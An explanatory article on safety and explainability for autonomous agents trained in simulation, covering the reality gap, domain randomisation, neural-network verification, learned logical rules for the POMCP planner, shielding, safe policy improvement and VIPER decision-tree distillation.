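# Safe and explainable autonomous agents, from simulation to the real world

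## What safe and explainable mean for an agent trained in simulation

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions to reach a goal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists self-driving cars, camera drones and a delivery robot among those already in use. Many agents now learn their behaviour in a simulator, a program that computes what a robot would sense and how it would move. Engineers then install the learned behaviour on the physical robot. Researchers working on safe and explainable agents try to keep that robot from doing harm and to let people find out why it acts as it does. The phrase "safe and explainable" comes from *Developing safe and explainable autonomous agents* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, 2024), which summarises work at the University of Verona on planning, robot control,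 proofs about neural networks and fault detection.

"Safe" and "explainable" each have several meanings, and a robot can be safe in one sense and dangerous in another. One example is a small wheeled robot that learns in simulation to carry parcels along an office corridor.

### The corridor as a decision process

The robot reads its lidar, which uses laser beams to measure the distance to the nearest surfaces, several times a second and then drives forward or turns. Researchers model tasks like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states (where the robot is, which way it faces, where the obstacles and people are), actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the designer assigns to each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action alone determine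 those probabilities.

A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to maximise the expected value of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Designers express what they want from the agent through the reward. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained hundreds of policies for a wheeled robot. They rewarded progress towards the target, added 1 for arrival, and subtracted 1 for a collision and 0.001 at every step to discourage long routes. Because a collision under such a scheme only reduces the total reward, training can produce a policy that still collides occasionally.

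The delivery robot never observes the full state. Its beams stop at the first surface, so its readings miss a person behind a half-open door, even though that person is part of the state. The partially observable version of the model (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a sensor model that links states to observations. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and reading. For example, it might raise the probability that someone is behind the door from 10 to 60 per cent when the door moves. The policy now maps beliefs to actions. Robots with learned policies rarely compute the full belief. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, note that they often use a short vector of features from the raw sensor data instead.

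### Why training happens in simulators, and what they get wrong

A robot that learns by trial and error in a real corridor can hit walls and people. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write that training mostly stays inside simulators because harmful actions have consequences in the real world and real-world data is scarce. Bigazzi (2023), in *Autonomous Embodied Agents*, adds that simulation is faster and cheaper. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, needed 40.5 hours to run 405 test drives of a small indoor robot, with a person monitoring, and under a minute to compute the matching drives in simulation.

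The reality gap is the difference between a simulator and the physical world. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected return of a policy π in each world. Nobody can remove the reality gap entirely, but a policy still transfers if it tolerates the differences. A small performance gap does not guarantee that a policy is useful or safe. A robot that stands still in both worlds may have a gap of zero, and because J is an average, a policy with a small gap can still cause one bad collision among many quick deliveries.

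Aljalbout and colleagues list many parts of the reality gap that apply to the delivery robot. Simulators often add sensor noise with a fixed bell-shaped distribution, while real depth sensors lose data at the edges of objects and their errors vary with distance and surface. Floor friction is hard to measure and changes over time. A battery's voltage drops under load, so the real motors produce less force than the simulated ones. Simulated people follow simple scripts, and simulated rooms leave out much of the clutter of real ones. Another difference bears directly on safety. Engineers commonly add protections such as virtual walls to the real robot but leave them out of the simulator, so the policy first runs with them on the real robot.

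The delay between sensing and acting is easy to underrate. *Physical AI* (2026), on humanoid robots, writes the total delay as the sum of delays in perception, state estimation, policy computation, communication and actuation. If these add up to 200 milliseconds, a delivery robot travelling at one metre per second moves 20 centimetres between taking a sensor reading and acting on it.

The gap between simulation and the real world depends partly on what the policy receives as input. *NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026) trains navigation policies for a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, and traces the gap to sensor noise, perception failures, latency and control response. Raw camera images differ so much between simulation and the real world that the policy instead receives 144 distances to fixed obstacles, along with the position, velocity and size of moving ones.

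Training itself creates a more awkward problem, because reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the return, including behaviour that exploits mistakes in the simulator. Kadian and colleagues found this on a robot much like the one in the corridor. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles, loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator, and ran nine trained policies along the same routes in the real room and the simulation. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. This was largely because of how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated agent that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies had learned to cut corners by sliding, but the real robot's bump sensors force it to stop.

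With sliding switched off in the test simulator and its artificial motor noise set to zero, the correlation rose to 0.844. That number is probably somewhat too high, since the team chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and the same room. Sliding also doesn't explain all the results. Of the three policies that worked directly from colour images, the one trained with sliding on (and without motor noise) scored best on the physical robot. Still, researchers seem to have learned the lesson about collisions. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that although sliding remained Habitat's default, all but one of the navigation codebases it lists switch it off.

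### Domain randomisation

The standard remedy for the reality gap is domain randomisation: engineers vary the simulator's parameters during training, so that the policy meets many slightly different worlds. Let ξ be one draw of friction, mass, delay and so on, and ρ the distribution from which the engineers draw it. Training then maximises

J(π) = E_{ξ∼ρ} [ expected return of π in the MDP that ξ defines ],

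an average over a family of MDPs, as *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out. The hope is that the real corridor lies close to some member of the family. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) gives an idea of the ranges in use. Its training for a legged robot varied body mass, ground friction, gravity and motor strength, delayed the terrain readings by up to 60 milliseconds, shifted the position estimate by up to 20 centimetres and gave the robot random pushes.

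Simulated scores can fail to show that a policy needs randomisation, because a policy can do very well in the simulator it was fitted to. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a policy trained without randomisation survived 95 per cent of simulated runs on one level, against 91 and 94 per cent for two policies trained with it. The policy that scored 95 per cent also had an easier test, since its simulator's noise was switched off. On the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomisation vibrated violently and fell at once.

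Randomisation gives no guarantee for arbitrary conditions, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, and too wide a range can make a robot cautious or imprecise even on an ordinary floor. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known mathematical bounds on the gap between simulation and reality under randomisation all assume a finite set of actions, while most robot controllers issue continuous commands. The objective is also still an average, so a policy can score well on it and still hit someone in a rare case, such as a corridor where the floor is wet and the lidar is slow.

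### Three meanings of "safe"

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the field's terminology "heavily overloaded". They find "safe" used for consistent performance, respect for constraints, a reward that matches the task's true aim, and systems that let people intervene. For the delivery robot, we need to separate three more specific claims because each depends on different evidence.

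The weakest meaning of safe is that accidents are rare on average. The usual tool is a constrained MDP, which has a reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for each collision. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit. With a limit of 0.01 collisions per delivery, the robot may expect ten collisions in 1,000 deliveries and still comply. All ten could happen at the same blind corner, or to the one colleague whose wheelchair footrests sit below the laser beams. Some versions limit the probability that the total cost passes a threshold. Others require the cost to stay within its limit at every step, which is close to a different idea of safety.

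In this stricter sense, a robot is safe if it never violates a stated safety property. A safety property specifies exactly what an agent must never do under given conditions. For example, a robot must not drive forward if an obstacle is less than 20 centimetres ahead and the left is clear. A single input that violates the property, however rare, disproves the claim that the robot is safe. Test drives can find violations, but they cannot rule them out across a continuous range of sensor readings. Ruling them out requires formal verification, which either proves that the property holds for every input in a stated range or finds an input that violates it. The weakness of this method is that the proof covers only what people have specified.

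"Safe" can also mean no worse than the existing system. Suppose the building has an older robot that runs on hand-written rules. Safe policy improvement starts with those rules as a baseline and a log of past trips, and looks for a new policy whose expected return is at least as high as the baseline's. Bianchi and colleagues describe one such method, SPIBB, which keeps to the baseline for state-action pairs that are rare in the log. This suits a company that can't tolerate even a temporary drop in performance. But the guarantee covers only expected return relative to the baseline. So if the old robot clipped door frames, the new one may too, and it may even clip more of them if it delivers faster.

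### Kinds of explanation, and faithfulness

An explanation is an account, usable by a person or a program, of why an agent acted as it did or how it acts in general. "It stopped outside room 12 because the front beam read 15 centimetres" explains one action. "It turns towards the more open side whenever something is within half a metre" is meant to explain a whole policy. An accident investigator will want to know why the robot made that one stop, but a building manager deciding whether to admit the robot needs the general rule, because a good explanation of one stop is little evidence of why the robot will stop next time.

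An explanation can be the decision-making model itself or a separate account of it. In the first case, a designer builds a readable model from the start, such as a short decision tree or a set of logical rules, and lets it drive the robot, so anyone who reads the model can see how it decides. In the second, the designer trains a neural network and explains it afterwards, perhaps by fitting a small tree to its recorded decisions or by estimating which inputs most influenced an output. This leaves the network's performance unchanged, but the explanation may not match what the network does. For example, a tree that matches the network on 97 per cent of recorded steps may be wrong about the 3 per cent in which a person was close by.

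A faithful explanation reflects what actually determined the action, whereas a plausible one only has to sound right to its audience. For example, the agents that slid along walls in Habitat drove into them because contact carried the agents round corners. Someone who watched one hug a corner might reasonably explain that it was taking the shortest route to the goal, but only the faithful explanation would let them predict that the real robot will get stuck.

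Researchers can measure an explanation's plausibility by asking people, but testing its faithfulness requires an experiment on the agent. If the explanation is that a robot stopped for a person on its left, they can delete the person from the input, change nothing else and see whether the robot still stops. If it does, the person was not needed for the stop, but the result still takes some interpreting because a second obstacle might have been sufficient on its own. The problem is worse when a language model writes the explanation, because it can produce fluent reasons with no connection to the steering. Researchers have begun to run such tests on driving models that explain their actions in words.

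### The verification query

Formal verification of a neural network N starts with a query made of a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. The verifier checks whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). It returns SAT ("satisfiable") and such an x if one exists, and UNSAT otherwise. Q usually describes unwanted outputs. In that case, x is a counterexample to the safety property, and UNSAT proves that the property holds for every input that satisfies P.

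Amir and colleagues work through a toy network with two inputs and one output. It computes two weighted sums, passes each through a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), and takes a weighted sum of the results. For the input (2, 3), the first two sums are 20 and −7, the ReLUs turn these into 20 and 0, and the output is 40.

Suppose the claim is that the output is always below 7. The claim does not restrict the inputs, so P is "true", and Q is the negation of the claim, "the output is at least 7". The verifier returns SAT with a counterexample such as (0, 2), for which the network gives 22, so the claim is false. The input (2, 3) also refutes it, but a verifier only has to produce one counterexample.

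For the delivery robot, P might be that the front beam reads under 20 centimetres and the left beams read over a metre, while the other inputs can take any value in their range. Q would be that the network scores "forward" above both turns.

The general problem is NP-complete, as Bianchi and colleagues note. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but every known method for finding one, or ruling them all out, has a worst case in which the work explodes as the network grows. This is largely because of the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. A network with 32 of them, the size that Amir and colleagues used on their wheeled robot, has up to 2³² on-off patterns, about 4.3 billion. Practical verifiers can rule out many patterns at once, but how much this helps depends on the network and the property.

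A proof of this kind helps with the reality gap because it holds wherever the readings come from. If the network never chooses "forward" for any input in P, that is as true in the corridor as in the simulator. A count of simulated collisions does not offer that guarantee. However, the proof covers only the network's inputs and outputs. If the laser passes through a glass door, the front beam reports open space, the input falls outside P, and the robot drives into the glass without violating the property. Properties that span several steps are harder to prove because each action changes the next input, so a single query must include several runs of the network.

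### How an explanation can serve verification

A verifier needs a precisely stated property and a network it can analyze, and people need to be able to interpret the result. Explanations can help meet all three needs, in four ways.

- An explanation can supply the words in which a property is written. The delivery network takes in a row of numbers, while people think in terms such as "blocked" or "probably occupied". Bianchi and colleagues have users define concepts of this sort, and then learn logical rules over them from an agent's recorded behaviour. Rules in the same kind of language can serve as specifications for a planner. Someone should read a learned rule before it becomes a requirement, because rules learned from flawed behaviour may write the flaw into the specification.

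- It can be the simpler object that gets verified. A checker can go through every branch of a small decision tree, where the original network might defeat it. The result is a proof about the tree. It carries over to the robot only if the tree does the driving, or if somebody has also bounded how far the tree and the network can differ.

- It can be what a verifier returns. The pair (0, 2) is a very small explanation of why the toy claim fails, and for the delivery robot the equivalent would be one set of beam readings at which it drives into an obstacle. A counterexample is hard to dispute, since anyone can run the network on it and watch the fault recur. It leaves open how many other such inputs exist and what they have in common.

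- It can show a person where to look. Bianchi and colleagues describe a fault detector, tested on data from a service robot called Pepper, that measures how strongly the robot's signals depend on one another. When a dependence changes, the signals involved hint at the source of the fault. Such a hint proves nothing, and its value lies in the hours it saves an engineer who would otherwise check every sensor and motor in turn.

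## A planning agent whose behaviour is turned into logical rules

Rocksample is a standard test problem for planning under uncertainty. A robot moves one cell at a time on an N × N grid that holds M rocks. It knows where the rocks are but not which are valuable. Sampling a valuable rock earns 10 points, sampling a worthless one loses 10, and leaving the grid on the right also earns 10. The robot can also check a rock from a distance, and the reading is more reliable when the robot is closer. With four rocks, the robot has ten actions: four moves, sample, exit, and one check per rock.

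Rocksample is a POMDP because the value of each rock is hidden, and the belief includes one probability per rock. Researchers at Verona used it to extract readable rules from a planner and then added those rules to the planner. The problem exists only as a computer program, so every result on it comes from simulation.

### How the planner chooses an action

An exact solution would need the best action for each of infinitely many possible beliefs. Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP), which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, avoids this by working out an action only for the robot's current belief. It needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and computes what happens next.

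1. The planner stores the belief as a set of particles. A particle is one complete guess about the hidden state, such as "rock 1 is valuable and rock 2 is worthless". If rock 1 is valuable in 50 of 100 particles, the belief that it is valuable stands at 50 per cent.
2. The planner draws one particle, treats it as the truth, and simulates a possible future from it. It records the results in a tree that branches on actions and observations. This is Monte Carlo tree search: the planner estimates the worth of an action by averaging over many random futures that begin with it.
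3. Inside the tree, a formula called UCT picks each simulated action. When the simulation reaches a point that the tree does not yet cover, the planner continues with random actions. This last stretch is the rollout.
4. After all the simulations, the robot carries out the action with the highest estimated return. It receives a real observation, the planner updates the particles to match, and the process starts again.

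UCT balances trying neglected actions against exploiting good ones. It picks the action a with the largest value of

V(ha) + c · √( log N(h) / N(ha) ).

Here h is the history so far, V(ha) is the average return from taking a after h, N(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through h, N(ha) is the number that then took a, and c is a hand-tuned constant. Suppose c is 5 and 100 simulations have passed through a point in the tree. Of these, 80 moved east, with an average return of 6, and 5 checked rock 2, with an average return of 4. Moving east scores about 7.2 and checking the rock about 8.8, so the next simulation checks the rock, even though its average return is lower. As the simulations try each action more often, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mostly on the average returns.

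Meli, Castellini and Farinelli (2024), in *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs*, work through a tiny version with a 2 × 2 grid and two rocks. The robot starts directly south of rock 1 and gives each rock a 50 per cent chance of being valuable. It checks rock 1, and its belief that the rock is valuable rises to 80 per cent. It then moves north onto the rock and samples it.

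That run is easy to follow, but on a larger grid the reasons for an action are spread over thousands of random simulations. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023) point out in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* that there is also no stored policy to inspect, because the planner computes an action only for beliefs the robot reaches. People can instead inspect a trace, the recorded sequence of beliefs and chosen actions.

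### Fitting thresholds to a person's template

Someone who knows a robot often has a rough idea of how it should behave without knowing the exact numbers. Mazzi and colleagues have that person write a rule template, a logical formula with free thresholds. A solver then finds the thresholds from traces of the robot's behaviour. Their example is a warehouse robot that should drive fast when it is confident that the aisle is uncluttered. The fitted rule might be that the robot usually drives fast when the probability of clutter is below 7 per cent.

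Suppose the template for rocksample is that a robot standing on a rock samples it if and only if its belief that the rock is valuable is at least x per cent, and that the traces contain five decisions made on a rock. The robot sampled when its belief was 95, 92 and 60 per cent, and checked again when it was 88 and 70 per cent. No value of x fits all five decisions, but any value above 88 and up to 92 fits four.

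A MaxSMT solver can find such values. An ordinary SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that make a whole set of logical and arithmetic conditions true. A MaxSMT solver looks for values that meet all the hard conditions and as many of the soft ones as possible. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021), each step recorded in a trace adds a soft condition, and hard conditions keep every probability threshold between 0 and 1. The problem is NP-hard, but fitting a rule never took more than a minute, even in the more demanding test, a robot speed-control task.

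The decision to sample at 60 per cent is flagged because no good threshold explains it. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) says a rule properly describes a trace only if the robot takes the action exactly when the conditions hold, so not acting when they hold counts against the rule as much as acting when they don't. The planner may have made a mistake, or the template may leave out a good reason for the flagged decision.

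Mazzi and colleagues tested whether flags catch real faults by deliberately giving the planner a wrong value of c or too few particles. A wrong c is a realistic fault and hard to spot because it only occasionally spoils a decision. They compared their method with Isolation Forest, a general anomaly detector, and credit their method's advantage to the expert knowledge in the template.

A person can also use a hard condition to require, for instance, that the risk of a collision never exceeds 5 per cent. The solver then finds the rule that stays closest to the planner's behaviour while meeting that requirement. This can stop rules learned from flawed behaviour from preserving the flaw, but only if somebody thought to rule that flaw out.

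### Learning whole rules from examples

To write a template, a person must already know roughly what the rule looks like. In Meli and colleagues' method, the user supplies only a vocabulary, and a technique called inductive logic programming finds the rules. For rocksample, the two main terms are dist(R,D), meaning that rock R is D steps away, and guess(R,P), meaning that rock R has a P per cent chance of being valuable. Other terms describe the direction of a rock and which rocks the robot has already sampled. All of these terms come from the definition of the problem, so the user doesn't need to know a good strategy.

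A learning task consists of background knowledge B, a search space S of candidate rules, and a set of examples E. The aim is to find a set of rules H within S that, together with B, logically implies E. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) adds that H should be as short as possible, to make it easier to read. Real traces are rarely consistent enough for a perfect fit, so the learner, a program called ILASP, looks for rules that explain as many examples as possible.

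Each step of a trace becomes an example made up of the action taken, the alternatives not taken, and the context. In the 2 × 2 run, the first step has check(1) as the action and check(2) as an alternative, and its context includes guess(1,50), guess(2,50), dist(1,1) and dist(2,2). The alternatives are essential because, without them, a rule that always permitted every action would explain every example.

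Meli and colleagues collected their traces on a 12 × 12 grid with four rocks. They ran POMCP 1,000 times with 32,768 simulations per step and kept the 492 runs that scored above average. These gave 8,487 examples, and ILASP searched about 29,500 candidate rules in roughly six minutes. Bianchi and colleagues say the method needs fewer than 800 trajectories. This is consistent with a test in which rules learned from a random 80 per cent of the runs used the same terms and thresholds as those learned from the full set. Generating the traces and learning the rules took about 20 minutes, while a neural network needed about 20,000 practice episodes and an hour and a half to reach a stable score on the same grid.

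More data did not always produce better rules. With POMCP, rules from 60 per cent of the runs performed worse than rules from 40 per cent. Meli and colleagues found a likely reason by reading the rules. The set from 60 per cent let the robot head for any unsampled rock whose probability of being valuable was *at most* 80 per cent, including rocks that were almost certainly worthless. With a neural network that had the same flaw, they would have seen only a lower score and had to investigate the cause.

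### One rule, three uses

This is the learned rule for sampling, with P for the probability as in Bianchi and colleagues' notation:

`sample(R) :- target(R), dist(R,D), D ≤ 0, not sampled(R), guess(R,P), P ≥ 90.`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". The robot should sample rock R if R is its current target, it is standing on R, it has not sampled R, and it believes R is at least 90 per cent likely to be valuable.

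Suppose the robot arrives at its target, rock 3, with dist(3,0) and guess(3,75). The last condition for sampling fails. Under another learned rule, the robot should check an unsampled rock it is standing on if the probability is 80 per cent or less, so it should check rock 3. If the reading raises the belief to 93 per cent, all the conditions for sampling hold.

The threshold of 90 is sensible, even though sampling has a positive expected reward at anything above 50 per cent, because a check only takes time. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Meli and colleagues used, and assuming that a check made on the spot is perfectly reliable, sampling at once is better than checking first only above about 95 per cent if nothing else is left to collect. If another 10 points lie ahead, the break-even point falls to about 91 per cent. ILASP recovered the threshold from the planner's behaviour without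 being given the rewards.

The rule explains why the robot checked rock 3 again before sampling it: the robot was only 75 per cent sure. It also lets people compare the planner with human advice. The learned rules resemble the heuristic that Silver and Veness wrote for rocksample, but they cannot express its limit of five checks per rock because the vocabulary has no term for the number of times a rock has been checked.

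The explanation is only partly faithful. Meli and colleagues give the sampling rule a confidence of 65 per cent, based on how many examples it covers, so it does not account for about a third of them. The two rules above also leave a gap at 85 per cent, where neither applies to a rock under the robot and the planner must decide without them. Decision trees copied from neural networks raise the same question of how far a readable copy may differ from its original.

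The rule can also act as a shield. While the belief about rock 3 is 75 per cent, the shield removes sample(3) from the list of actions, and the planner picks the best remaining action. Mazzi and colleagues build shields like this from their fitted templates, and report that the shielded planner collected more reward than the unshielded one. Their shields accept an action if its risk stays below a set limit, which suits problems where every action carries some risk.

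*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) takes a stricter approach, using shields to block any action that would violate a specification. The specification requires that the robot reach a goal with probability one and have zero probability of reaching an unsafe state. The shields come from the specification and the model rather than from recorded behaviour, so a badly behaved planner cannot corrupt them. A later case describes shields that act only where a verifier has not certified the policy.

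Finally, the rule can guide the search. When it recommends sample(3), Meli and colleagues start that branch of the tree as if ten simulations of it had already produced good results. They also weight the random choice of actions in rollouts. A recommended action's weight is its rule's confidence, and every other action's weight is the lowest confidence of any rule, 57 per cent. If sampling were the only recommended action among the ten, its chance of being chosen at each step of a rollout would be about 11 per cent, against 10 per cent for each of the others. The difference is small, but the planner applies it at every step of thousands of rollouts.

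### What the rules save

On the training grid, POMCP with rules needed 2¹⁰ (1,024) simulations per step to match the score that plain POMCP reached with 2¹⁵ (32,768). Each simulation took longer because the planner had to evaluate the rules, but the time per decision still fell from about 1 second to 0.1 seconds. With eight rocks on the same grid, it fell from 1.1 seconds to 0.2 seconds.

The rules also worked on grids that had played no part in the learning. Meli and colleagues went up to 24 × 24 with four and eight rocks. With 2¹⁵ simulations, the guided planner clearly beat the plain one there and roughly matched the heuristic that Silver and Veness wrote by hand. The hardest test was a 20 × 20 grid with 20 rocks and 26 actions:

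| Planner | Average discounted return | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain POMCP | 9.83 | not given |
| POMCP with learned rules | 13.99 | about 16 seconds |
| POMCP with the handwritten heuristic | 16.32 | about 34 seconds |

The learned rules close a bit under two thirds of the gap between no advice and expert advice. Sixteen seconds per step would be too slow for most moving robots, so the time saved matters more at the smaller sizes.

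The benefit depends on the problem and the planner. Meli and colleagues repeated the work on pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only nearby cells. ILASP learned one rule: move in a direction if there is no wall and the chance of a ghost within six steps is at most 50 per cent. The rule made no significant difference with POMCP, which they attribute to the game having only four actions. With DESPOT, a planner that relies heavily on guidance about which branches to explore, the same rule raised the average return on a small map from 2.67 to 53.42 when the planner had no other task knowledge.

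### What happens when the rules are wrong

Rules learned from small or badly played examples will sometimes be wrong. To test how much harm this does, Meli and colleagues generated poor traces by giving the planner only 2¹⁰ simulations per step. The resulting rules ignored value when choosing a target, sent the robot to any unsampled rock within two steps, and lowered the threshold for sampling to 70 per cent. They also made the robot leave once it had sampled a quarter of the rocks and some rock looked unpromising.

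The team then put these rules into POMCP in two ways. With the soft weights described above, the planner scored nearly as well as plain POMCP, though the loss was somewhat larger on big grids. When the team set the weight of every action outside the rules to zero in rollouts, the score fell sharply. Soft weights leave every action possible, so with enough simulations the planner can still recover from bad rules. DESPOT has less protection because its version of the method already gives zero weight to actions outside the rules, and the bad rules greatly reduced its performance unless it had other good information about the task.

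DoorKey tests the problem in a different setting, where the agent has to learn by trial and error. It is another simulated grid world. The agent must pick up the key that matches the colour of a door, open the door and reach a green square. It sees at most a 7 × 7 patch in front of it and gets a reward only on reaching the goal, with a larger reward for using fewer steps. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took three rules that Rishi Hazra and Luc De Raedt had learned on a 5 × 5 map with one key:

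- pick up a key if it matches the door and you are carrying nothing
- open a locked door if you are carrying the matching key
- go to the goal once the way is unlocked.

These rules still hold on an 8 × 8 map with four keys, but they are incomplete because the agent may first have to search for the right key, and no rule covers searching. According to Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, an agent using the knowledge from the small map wrongly heads towards the goal instead of exploring the grid at the start.

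Veronese and colleagues added the rules to a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return of each action. During training, a DQN agent acts randomly with probability ε, which falls over time, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The team made the random choices favour recommended actions by giving each of them a weight of ρ and each other action a weight of 1 − ρ. With five actions, one recommendation and ρ = 0.8, the recommended action has a 50 per cent chance and each of the others 12.5 per cent. The team also scaled up the agent's estimates for recommended actions, by a factor that shrinks as ε falls. This is soft guidance again, but here it weakens as the network learns.

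The main baseline was a reward machine, a form of reward shaping that gives the agent extra reward as it progresses through a prescribed sequence of subgoals. On the 8 × 8 map with one key, all the methods did about equally well. With two or four keys, soft guidance clearly outperformed the reward machine and earned more than twice the return of plain DQN. On 16 × 16 maps, it was the only method to get an acceptable return with one or two keys, and all the methods did about equally badly with four. The results are averages over five training runs per method, a small number for reinforcement learning.

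Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, found a similar pattern with PPO, a different and more widely used training algorithm. Their reward machine never rose above zero return on the four-key maps. A version of PPO that made recommended actions more likely early in training came close to the best possible return, even on the 16 × 16 map with four keys. This boost fades to zero, so the final policy is an ordinary neural network.

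One plausible reason reward shaping does so badly here is that it changes what the agent is trying to achieve. In Murari and colleagues' set-up, the agent gets a small bonus for following the rules and a penalty for departing from them, so an agent that has to search for a key is penalised for doing the right thing. Soft guidance changes only which actions the agent tries, not the reward, so the agent can use experience to correct the advice.

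Neither team ran a hard shield on DoorKey. The nearest evidence comes from Veronese and colleagues, who varied ρ on the 8 × 8 map with four keys. The return fell when ρ was 0.5 or below, because the agent made too little use of the rules, and when ρ was close to 1, because the agent trusted them too much. Murari and colleagues say in a footnote that full confidence would amount to shielding and would leave the search incomplete. Given this evidence and the collapse of POMCP under hard pruning, a shield built from the one-key rules would probably do badly on the four-key map.

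Soft guidance can reduce performance too. In WaterWorld, a simulated task where the agent must touch coloured balls in a set order, Murari and colleagues tried a variant that puts the rules into the training objective. This variant did worse than plain PPO on one of the harder versions of the task.

A more basic limitation for safety is that soft guidance speeds up learning but forbids nothing. It can still work when some rules are bad because the agent can ignore them, but the agent can ignore good rules too. A rule about something that must never happen belongs in a shield, and a person should check it first. A rule that only summarises how an agent behaved on small maps is safer as soft guidance.

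### Safe policy improvement

Safe policy improvement is useful when nobody can write rules worth enforcing but an existing policy works tolerably well. It guarantees that the new policy will be no worse than the old one. SPIBB (Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping) lets the new policy depart from the old one only where the log has plenty of data. For example, if a rocksample robot's log has 500 cases of sampling in some state and only three of leaving early, the new policy may sample more often in that state but will not leave early more often than before.

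SPIBB doesn't scale to large problems. Bianchi and colleagues describe a version called MCTS-SPIBB that uses Monte Carlo tree search, so it computes the improved policy only for states the agent meets. They tested it on SysAdmin, a simulated task of keeping a network of computers running. With up to 35 machines, it was the only method of its kind that could compute an improved policy. If each machine is either working or broken, 35 machines have 2³⁵ possible states, or about 34 billion.

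The tree-search version keeps SPIBB's guarantee only asymptotically, as the number of simulations grows without limit, so a robot that must act within a second gets an approximation. Marzari and colleagues mention a newer method from the same group that learns from logged data. Its statistical guarantees cover undesirable behaviours that people specify in advance, as well as expected return.

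## Decision trees and behaviour graphs that stand in for a network

A trained network gives an action for any input, but a reader can predict almost nothing about that action from the network's weights. Researchers therefore build simpler models that summarise the network. A summary can have hundreds of branches if a prover will check it, as long as each branch is exact, but one meant for people has to be short and can be rough. VIPER (2018) copies a network into a decision tree that a prover can check, and xSRL (2025) draws a graph of an agent's behaviour that people can read. In both cases the network may act differently from its summary, so a conclusion about the summary may not hold for the network.

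### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to its input, each comparing one number with a threshold, such as whether a pole leans more than 2 degrees to the right. The results lead to a leaf, which specifies an action. Good trees are hard to train by trial and error, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama first train a neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it, a method called distillation (*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, 2018).

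The obvious approach is to record the network at work and fit a tree to the recording. This tends to fail because the tree makes small mistakes that lead to states the network never visited, and the recording has no advice for those. VIPER's remedy is dataset aggregation, which it takes from an earlier algorithm called DAGGER:

1. Run the network and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
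3. Run the tree, and record the states it reaches along with the action the network would have chosen in each.
4. Add these to the earlier records, fit a new tree to all of them, and repeat from step 3. At the end, keep the tree that does best in validation.

DAGGER counts every disagreement as equally bad. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly. The weight of a state s is

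w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the network's expected return from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the network afterwards. Suppose a delivery robot faces a wall, where stopping is worth 10 and driving on is worth −5. The weight is 15. In an open hall, where turning left is worth 10 and turning right 9.8, the weight is 0.2. VIPER then draws the wall state 75 times as often as the hall state when it fits the tree.

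This makes the trees much smaller. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) to play the video game Pong perfectly, while DAGGER needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. The weights are also a safety weakness because they come from the network's own estimates, so a danger that the network never learned about gets little weight in the tree.

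### What the prover found

A tree is easier to verify than a network because each leaf assigns a single action to a simple box of inputs. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so a prover has only 16 cases to check for one decision, whereas a network with 32 ReLUs can have billions of on-off patterns. The cases still multiply when a property spans several steps, but a solver can rule out most combinations quickly.

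Bastani and colleagues' most complete proof is for a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle at the bottom has to keep it in play. The state consists of five numbers that give the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. To prove that the paddle never misses, however long the game lasts, they showed that a ball starting anywhere in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. Forty steps are enough because the screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step. The same result applies again each time the ball returns, so the game never ends.

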